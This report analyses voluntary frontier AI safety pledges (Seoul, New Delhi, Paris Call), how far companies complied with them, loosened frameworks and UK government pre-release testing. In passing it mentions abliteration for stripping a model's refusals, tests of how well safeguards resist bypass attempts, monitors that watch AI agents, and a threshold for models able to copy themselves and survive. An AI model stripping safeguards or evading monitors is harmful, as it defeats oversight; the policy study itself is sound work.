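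Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025): Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. This brought the total to twenty. Signatories were due to publish their frameworks by the summit three days later, so the new signatories either had a framework almost ready or would miss the deadline.

At the same summit, Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at Cohere, a Canadian developer that had signed the commitments, questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term, MLex reported. Cohere's reporting centred on privacy, security and the effects of AI in different languages, while others, Hooker said, were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". Companies with different priorities had signed the same text, and policymakers would have to reconcile their answers.

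### New Delhi: an easy request

India asked the companies for two commitments, which Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, announced on 19 February 2026. Neither requires a company to test for dangerous abilities or to hold back a model.

The companies' first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems. The ministry hopes this will help governments understand the effects of AI on jobs, skills and productivity. Kumar says companies could release the information themselves or through international collaborations. The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next AI summit, which is in Geneva in June 2027.

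The other commitment is to improve how companies evaluate AI across languages, cultures and local uses. Companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), while keeping "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The accounts of the pledge include no minimum number of languages and no performance level for models to reach. A company that tested one model in one more Indian language could reasonably claim progress.

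India also did not appoint anyone to check whether companies kept their pledges. The Asia Group expects companies to report through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. This framework, developed from a G7 initiative, is a set of questions that companies answer about their own practices. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that its flexibility helped a variety of organisations take part, and that those submitting reports benefited internally. But the format made the reports hard to compare, so an Indian official would have trouble using them to tell whether Google had done more than Meta. Brookings recommended stronger verification.

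The Asia Group names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as signatories, along with the Indian organisations Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also lists Google and Meta, whose absence people noticed in Paris nine months later.

Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was less pleased. He said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome.

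Information on how people use AI would be valuable to a labour ministry, and a model that performs badly in Bengali may fail the people who most need it. India could get promises on both partly because the companies had commercial reasons to do the work. Those reasons make the pledge more likely to produce results on languages, but they also make it weak evidence of whether India could have obtained a promise the companies disliked.

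### The Paris Call: wide duties and soft conditions

President Macron's Paris Call returned to severe risks. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers subjects including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It is a joint text for governments, companies and researchers, so it isn't always clear who has promised what.

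The clearest company duties are in a passage addressed to developers of frontier models, who commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have a reliable way to halt any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or used only by their own staff.

This last duty applies before release, the stage that a host has most trouble influencing. A model running inside the company with access to important computer systems, for instance, can do harm before release, so a working way to stop it would be useful. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have downloaded. That exclusion is reasonable, but it lets an open-weight developer satisfy the clause while most copies of its model keep running.

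More seriously, the companies did not agree on when to use the mechanism. A company could build an excellent off switch, decide that a worrying test result did not justify using it, and still have kept its promise. The Seoul pledge at least tied the decision to stop to a threshold.

The commitment to support outside evaluation is so heavily qualified that it requires little. Developers will support qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives an outside laboratory a week with each new model can cite that as its existing practice, and a company that gives nobody access can argue that access would not be appropriate. The clause sets no minimum time for testing and doesn't require evaluation before release.

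Elsewhere the developers promise less. They "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through abliteration, which alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They "recognize" that companies need continuous risk management, thorough internal testing and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, but this wording sets no deadline.

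Governments and companies jointly agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do this, outsiders could compare models far more easily. The signatories were more hesitant about incidents, saying that they saw value in sharing information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The governments promised secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers.

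One commitment could turn out to be much stronger than the rest. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation, and they do not qualify this with "as appropriate". But the commitment applies only where an authority has set or recognised such standards, and the signatories did not settle which authority is competent when a company trains its models in one country and sells them in another. If it is the authority in the country where the company has its headquarters, most of the power over OpenAI and Anthropic lies with the United States, which did not sign. If French or Dutch authorities also count, the companies have made a substantial commitment to those governments.

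### Who signed in Paris

About 50 people took part in the talks on 9 November 2026, in Paris or by video, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the US Treasury secretary, whose government did not sign.

The list of signatories changed quickly. On the first day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, among them SaferAI and LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. The declaration remained open to new endorsements.

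The Dutch government's list of 10 November, the latest available, has nine governments and nine companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, together with Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are new on this list. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the Canadian list but is not on this one, and the Dutch government gave no reason. The government also did not list the civil society groups.

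The wording changed too. In the Canadian version, the participants want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch versions add "verification". The word appears in a passage on shared priorities and creates no new duty, but someone evidently wanted it included. It isn't clear which version each company had approved. When a host publishes a text while still collecting signatures, it is harder to hold anyone to the exact words.

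The British signature is useful because the United Kingdom has some legal power over Google DeepMind. But Google itself is missing, as are Meta and every Chinese developer. Only five of the twenty companies in the Seoul pledge are on the Dutch list for Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other fifteen include Amazon, Nvidia and xAI.

Why Google and Meta stayed out is unclear. They had signed in both Seoul and New Delhi, so they do not object to pledges as such. Fear of strict duties is a poor explanation on its own, because the Seoul pledge contained a firmer promise to stop. They may have disliked the sentence on national authorities, or thought that signing would annoy the US government, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft face the same government and signed.

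### The three pledges compared

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Sixteen, later twenty | At least eleven organisations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nine on the list of 10 November; no Google or Meta |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; assess risks; do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot stay below the company's thresholds | Publish anonymised information on AI use; improve testing across languages and cultures | Disclose capabilities and risks; support outside evaluation; have a way to shut models down; help to build a common evaluation framework |
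| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025, for the framework | The next summit, for the information on use | None |
| Measure of success | A public framework with thresholds that it is possible to test against | No target for languages, performance or amount of information | None yet; the signatories plan common standards |
| Checker | No common outside checker; each company explains what part outsiders play, "if at all" | No dedicated checker; companies may report through the Hiroshima framework | National authorities and independent evaluators, without specific names or powers |
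| Escape clauses | Approaches may change; companies may withhold sensitive information; several duties apply "as appropriate" | Companies choose their tools and test methods | Shutdown only for operations "within their control"; outside evaluation "as appropriate" |

The Paris Call looks weaker than the Seoul pledge in nearly every row of the table, and it is weaker for anyone trying to catch a company breaking its word. On 11 February 2025, a journalist could ask any Seoul signatory for its framework and treat its absence as a failure. The Paris Call sets no date for the common evaluation framework, so nobody can say that a signatory has missed the deadline.

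A deadline is most useful when the pledge also specifies what a company must produce. The New Delhi pledge has a deadline, but a company can meet it with a short report containing a few favourable figures. Companies that made the Seoul pledge had to publish a document with particular contents, including thresholds and examples. A company could still meet that deadline with a weak framework, but readers could compare it with the list of promised contents and see what was missing.

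Much also depends on who interprets a phrase like "as appropriate". The parties to a contract could ask a court to decide whether a refusal was reasonable, but under a pledge the company decides, and a host that disagrees can only complain. The phrase weakens a pledge most where outsiders cannot see what happened. In Seoul, the companies promised to assess risks before release, but only "as appropriate" before and during training, when the hosts already had the least information.

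A firmer Paris clause might have read: "From 1 July 2027, each developer will give an independent evaluator at least four weeks with every new frontier model before release, and will publish the evaluator's main findings." The public could see whether a company kept that promise. The company would also have to delay some releases, and might reasonably worry about a rival that had not signed. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to ask for softer wording or not attend.

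A host can still get many signatures for a text that is not vague. The Seoul pledge included a promise to stop and had sixteen signatories at the start, while the much softer Paris Call had ten. The Seoul hosts let the companies set the limits at which they would stop, and perhaps this made the promise acceptable.

### The criticism from CeSIA

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also noted that the text contains no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger that no signatory may exceed. For example, every developer might agree to withhold any model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack on a power grid without human help. As things stand, Anthropic could judge an ability too dangerous to release while OpenAI released a model with it, and neither would have broken the Paris Call.

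The criticism is correct about the text, since no company faces a penalty, a deadline or a common limit. In Seoul, too, each company chose its own limit, but it also promised to stop if it reached that limit. The Paris signatories did not repeat or strengthen that promise, though they have not withdrawn it, since they mention the Seoul pledge as groundwork.

Macron defends the text by arguing that AI is advancing fast and poses "real risks to our collective security", which countries and companies have to face together. After the meeting he announced commitments from everyone on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. "Everyone" is an exaggeration, because the United States took part without signing. The announcement also made the promise on evaluation sound much firmer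 than the clause itself, which uses the word "appropriate" twice.

The declaration also gives companies more practical reasons to help build the common framework, even though nobody can compel them to. The signatories want a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework, and they expect independent evaluation to build trust and so encourage more people to use AI. A bank or hospital may be more willing to buy a model if a credible outsider has tested it. A developer selling in nine countries would also rather satisfy one set of tests than nine.

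Starting with shared methods has some merit. Two companies cannot keep to the same limit on help with biological weapons if they measure that help differently, and the public repository could expose such differences. But the signatories could agree on tests and spend years refining them without deciding which result should stop a release.

Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission had appealed for mandatory testing in September. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris Call cites that appeal as part of its groundwork but lets the companies judge when outside evaluation is appropriate. Any government that signed the Paris Call could still test its sentence on "strict compliance" by setting a clear safety standard for frontier models. OpenAI,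 Anthropic and Microsoft would then have to follow the standard or explain why that government was not a competent authority.

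## Whether companies kept their pledges, and whether summits were the cause

A company that keeps a pledge may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. A company can also break a pledge and still test its models more carefully than it would have without one. Compliance and influence therefore need separate evidence. The evidence on compliance is much better, because anyone can look for a document on a company's website, while nobody can observe what the company would have done without the summit.

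Most of this evidence comes from Seoul, the only one of the three pledges whose deadline has passed.

### Who published a framework

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks whether the Seoul signatories have published the frameworks they promised. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

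Six developers had published no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai from China; Inflection AI from the United States; Mistral from France; and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists neither among the twelve, so eight signatories fell short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says all eight failed to honour their commitment, and notes that they include every Chinese signatory.

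Mistral's absence is the most awkward for host governments. France hosted the summit where the frameworks were due, and its government had far more power over Mistral, a French company, than over OpenAI. Mistral published no framework, and it signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

The total has stayed at twelve for a long time. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve names and still includes the "Beta" label that OpenAI dropped from its framework in April 2025. METR counted twelve again in December 2025. So did Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, last updated in March 2026.

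The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers only seven of the twenty signatories, including Z.ai and Mistral, neither of which had published a framework. Companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to publish one afterwards.

### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul signatories promised frameworks with particular contents, so a published framework may still fall short of the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of twelve published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not, although thresholds were central to the pledge. Nine described conditions for halting a release, and eight did so for halting development.

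By this reading, only six of the twenty signatories had put the main Seoul promises into a framework by the end of 2025, with all three elements present: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a weak condition counts as much as a strong one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to grade the frameworks' strength. They work for SaferAI, a research group that also signed the Paris Call. They took principles of risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 65 weighted criteria, which fall under four headings:

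- how a company identifies risks;
- how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable;
- how it reduces them;
- who inside the company makes the decisions and who checks them.

They then scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These figures look terrible partly because the standard is so high. AI companies have had a few years to learn how to manage risk, while nuclear engineers have had decades. A more useful comparison is with the best practices already in use among the twelve companies. A company that adopted all of them would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing a risk officer or letting auditors examine safety decisions requires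 no new science, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the most telling result for the Seoul pledge. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. The companies had promised thresholds that could be assessed, and without them an outsider cannot tell when a company ought to stop. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

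### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier set of pledges in more detail in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies made these eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, on subjects including testing, sharing information and protecting model weights. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently scored every company, using what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

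OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results. The two figures differ because Palantir gets no points in one version and full marks in the other. The next weakest area, at 34%, was third-party reporting, which means rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. Secrecy could plausibly explain low scores on weight security, since publishing details of a company's defences could help a thief. But a company that offers rewards for finding flaws wants people to know about the rewards, so the eight companies that scored zero on third-party reporting probably had no suitable scheme.

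Nearly all of the sixteen companies are American and made these promises to their home government, so the study cannot show what a summit achieves, but it gives hosts a useful comparison. The US government could regulate, investigate and buy from these companies, so they had more reason to keep a promise to it than one to the South Korean or British government. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul pledge. If public evidence showed that they had done only about half of what they promised at home, a host should not expect more from a similar pledge unless it has a better way of checking.

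Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their progress six months after making a commitment and say whether they did anything differently because of it. A host most needs to know that second point, but no host has made reporting it part of a pledge.

### Sorting the signatories by date

The pledge made at the Seoul summit can count as a success only for companies that had no framework before the summit and published one afterwards. Companies that already had a framework did not write it because of the pledge, and the pledge failed for companies that never published one.

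Three companies had frameworks before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that companies announced more than half of the known frameworks in 2025. The early copy of METR's list shows that all twelve had been published by mid-April of that year.

| First framework | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
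| Before the Seoul pledge of May 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Early 2025, around the February deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 7 |
| After mid-April 2025 | None known | 0 |
| Never, at the last count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | 8 |

At most, then, the summit led nine of the twenty signatories to publish a first framework. One of the nine, Magic, had a framework in 2024 but joined the pledge only in February 2025, so the figure falls to eight if only companies that signed before publishing count. Some of the nine would presumably have published anyway, which would make the summit's effect smaller still.

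METR (2025) wrote in its March edition that IBM and Samsung had published documents in response to the Seoul pledge. The companies apparently wrote these because of the summit, though neither document is a framework for severe risks.

Summits may also have had an effect before they opened. The British government was pressing developers to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, six weeks before that meeting. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul pledge. Both companies may have timed publication to a summit, although neither could have written its framework in a few days.

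Companies also influenced the host governments. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments were inspired by the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The hosts then asked other developers to adopt what these leading ones had invented. This was a sensible use of a summit, but it means that the pledge required the least change from the companies with the most advanced models. Of the nine companies whose safety frameworks the Future of Life Institute grades, the same three still score highest, with a B-minus for Anthropic, a C-plus for OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind.

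### Other reasons to publish

Companies copy each other's frameworks with or without a summit. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Imitation probably explains much of what the later frameworks contain, but it does not explain why seven companies published theirs in the same short period, well over a year after Anthropic, and several of them in the week of the Paris summit.

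Customers are another possible cause, though the evidence for their influence is indirect. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, published a framework that covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR notes that the framework does not focus solely on catastrophic risks. A bank choosing a supplier would care about insecure code and discrimination, so Cohere may have written the framework more for buyers than for the hosts of the Seoul summit. But customer demand does not easily explain why Cohere published it around the summit deadline.

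The most serious rival explanation is law, because companies would soon have had to write something similar anyway. By early 2025 the large developers knew that European rules for general-purpose models were coming, and California has since required large developers to publish frameworks too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the European and Californian requirements, while keeping its older framework as the foundation.

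The timing of the publications fits the summit better than it fits companies preparing for expected law. The European duties began in August 2025, six months after the burst of publications, and no new signatory appears to have published a framework when the duties took effect. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, which requires it to give the regulator a framework, but it has still not published one. Law may better explain why Meta or Amazon would keep a framework today than why they first published it in 2025.

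All twelve companies on METR's list signed the Seoul pledge, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and have no published framework. This is weak evidence that the pledge led companies to publish, because a company that already meant to publish had good reason to sign. Wang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in the White House pledges. The first group of signatories scored 69% on average and the second 45%, and the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. In China, where three companies signed the Seoul pledge and others did not, none of the three published a framework, so signing made no visible difference.

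The burst of frameworks around the deadline is the best evidence that the Seoul summit influenced companies. The summit probably prompted most of the seven frameworks of early 2025, or at least brought them forward. Californian law would probably have required the largest American companies among the seven to publish one within a year or so anyway. In their case, the hosts made a real but modest gain by getting a public document sooner.

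A framework then has to change what a company does with its models. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content to meet its policy's standard for chemical and biological risks, and put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it describes specific work that followed from a written rule. However, Anthropic wrote that rule before the Seoul summit.

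The signs are less encouraging at xAI, whose first framework came out around the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Meta told the Institute that it had substantially implemented its framework. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and the reviewers wanted Meta to set up an audit.

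### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn reported in Fortune that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

Google published its first safety report almost a month after the release, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The report did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI found that Google still did not name the testers, or say whether any government had taken part, in later technical reports up to June.

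On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. TIME reported that they accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges, said the release "sets a dangerous precedent", and asked the company to clarify its commitment. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later listed 63 parliamentarians. It quotes Browne warning of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treat their commitments as optional.

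Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested the model. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

Whether Google broke the Seoul pledge depends on which clause is considered. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before release, but not to publish the results on the same day. Google may have done all its tests on time and reported them late. PauseAI itself accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of this commitment. The White House pledge is clearer because it includes a commitment to publish reports on what models can do, including the safety tests, although its wording on timing is also loose.

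PauseAI has a better case on outside involvement. In Seoul, the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models. Google could have kept this promise with one sentence, but apparently failed to do so for months. PauseAI says the company did not give this information even when reporters asked for it.

The United Kingdom was well placed to influence Google in this dispute, since Google DeepMind has its main laboratory in London, the country had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and dozens of its legislators made the complaint. Still, the legislators could not penalise Google or order it to name its testers. The press may have achieved more than Parliament, since Google published its report and then amended it in the weeks after the story in Fortune. Google responded to the legislators' letter four months later by stating that it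 had done nothing wrong. The pledge gave critics a text to quote and journalists a reason to question Google, but Google still decided for itself whether it had complied.

### Conditions loosened after signing

A company can also stay within a pledge by changing its framework. The Seoul text allows this if the company publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The most complete public record of such changes is the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The changelog, the analysis by Williams and Freund, and OpenAI's own account show that several conditions became looser after May 2024.

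| Date | Company | Earlier condition | Later condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests for dangerous abilities every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards | Such a model triggers more tests and faster preparation of safeguards |
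| October 2024 | Anthropic | May loosen its rules because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" | May do so if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Define tests for the next level of danger before reaching the present one | No such commitment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements for high-risk models | May adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
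| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excludes all sophisticated insiders, and all those under a state's control |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No training or release unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Must delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |

Some of these changes are reasonable. Anthropic said that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In a review of the policy's first year, it also admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic relaxed the rule, but it was at least open about these lapses. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

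A less reassuring change came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect. It reasoned that the dangers in question were more likely to come from many people tricking the model than from an employee stealing it. This may be right, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had found an error in its rule or was having difficulty meeting it.

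### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's February 2026 revision concerns the central commitment of the Seoul pledge. The company had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It gave three main reasons for changing this: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had turned against regulation, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards needed for more advanced models. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

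The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

If instead Anthropic and a careless rival were both about to finish such a model, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the rival would have no strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But commercial pressure would be greatest in a close race with a careless rival, which is also when the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy would matter most.

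Opinions of the revision differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it abandons many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also criticised it at first, particularly because they thought dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Their view later became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, given its earlier escape clause, and preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the new requirement that it publish risk reports every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra openness.

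There is some evidence that companies other than Anthropic have also weakened their pledges. OpenAI added its clause on rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Under the clause, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta had also retreated. But in December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and release in those two companies' frameworks. The companies may have weakened their frameworks since then, or the reviewers may have read them more strictly than METR did.

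These revisions count against the idea that the Seoul summit reassured companies about their competitors. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic all signed the same promise to stop, which should have made each less afraid of stopping alone. Within two years, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added rivals' behaviour to their policies as a reason to do less. Evidently, they either did not trust the other signatories enough or were thinking of developers that had never signed.

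Anthropic followed the procedure it had agreed to in Seoul by publishing the new version and explaining it at length. A host government that objected would have had to argue that companies were free to change their approach but not to drop the promise to stop. The Seoul text can support either reading, and no one has the authority to choose between them.

### Judging New Delhi and the Paris Call

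It is too early to say whether companies have kept the New Delhi commitments, whose only deadline is the Geneva summit, or the Paris Call, which is a month old.

The dates from Seoul suggest that judging both questions requires a record of what each company was already doing before it signed. Anthropic, for instance, has published studies of how people use its models since February 2025, a year before the New Delhi summit. Another study in the series would keep its promise to India but would not be evidence that the summit influenced the company. A company releasing such figures for the first time would be better evidence, especially if it did so just before the summit and disclosed something it would have preferred to keep private.

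## Testing foreign models before release

A host government that wants more than a company's own account of a model has to examine the model. The British government has tried this for longer than any other host, through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute has no legal right to see unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) points out that no rulebook obliges developers to share their models for evaluation. Every test therefore depends on a company's consent and, as became clear in September 2026, on the White House.

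### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced in November 2023 that leading laboratories and governments would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The written statement from the summit's second day, published by the UK Government, was more cautiously worded. Participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and governments agreed that models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after release. No company committed to giving the British institute a particular model, or to doing so by a particular date.

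Like the later Seoul text, the statement gave governments a role in the outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries", so for OpenAI and Anthropic that role fell to the United States. Britain had two weaker grounds for asking to see their models: governments remained responsible for protecting citizens from models used on their territory, and they planned to share test results, where safe, with the countries where a model would be available.

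The UK Government presented the agreement as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models were safe. This was a fair description of the testing, but the companies still decided whether to release the models.

### Slow access, then agreements

The institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. It had access to Gemini Ultra before Google released it, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of a Financial Times story. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk.

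In spring 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its best model, without leaving time for a British test. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Politico may have missed some confidential tests, but Clegg's objection would apply to any host country, because France, Japan and India could ask for two weeks with a model just as Britain can.

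The British partly met this objection by testing together with the Americans. In April 2024 the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to run joint tests, and that autumn they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A developer could therefore satisfy both governments with one exercise. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the British institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. That total does not show how often companies granted access, because anyone can test a model that is already public. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise that used only publicly available models.

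UK AISI later made agreements with individual companies. Its blog describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models (September 2025), a research agreement with Google DeepMind (December 2025), and an agreement with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards (May 2026). The blog, where the institute lists its work, includes no agreement with Meta or xAI. These agreements are separate from the British government's broader partnerships with AI companies, which cover investment and public services.

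In 2024, officials expected legislation to establish the institute in law, which would have made it easier to bring in more companies. Two years later, access is still voluntary.

### How a test works

Testers usually access a model through an API, much as customers do, so the company keeps the weights and can end the test by closing their account.

The model a government tests may be unfinished. In November 2025, UK AISI published tests of whether a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 acted as its developers intended. A developer can keep changing a model after handing over a snapshot, so the results may not apply to the released version.

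To assess dangerous abilities, testers often want a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and anyone who stole the weights could use that ability. Testers measure what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

Some companies also supply documents and access to internal systems. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the institute prototype safeguards and unpublished details of its safety policies. By July 2026 an institute team was testing the monitors that frontier companies use to watch AI agents working inside those companies. This access is unusual for a foreign government because it covers a developer's internal operations as well as its products.

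Testers have no guaranteed amount of time with a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers complained of getting far less time with models before release. A hurried test can easily underestimate what a model can do. When UK AISI raised the usual limits on the computing power that AI agents could use during a test, it measured different capabilities and the agents solved harder tasks. A determined attacker may spend much more than a tester with a few days and a small budget.

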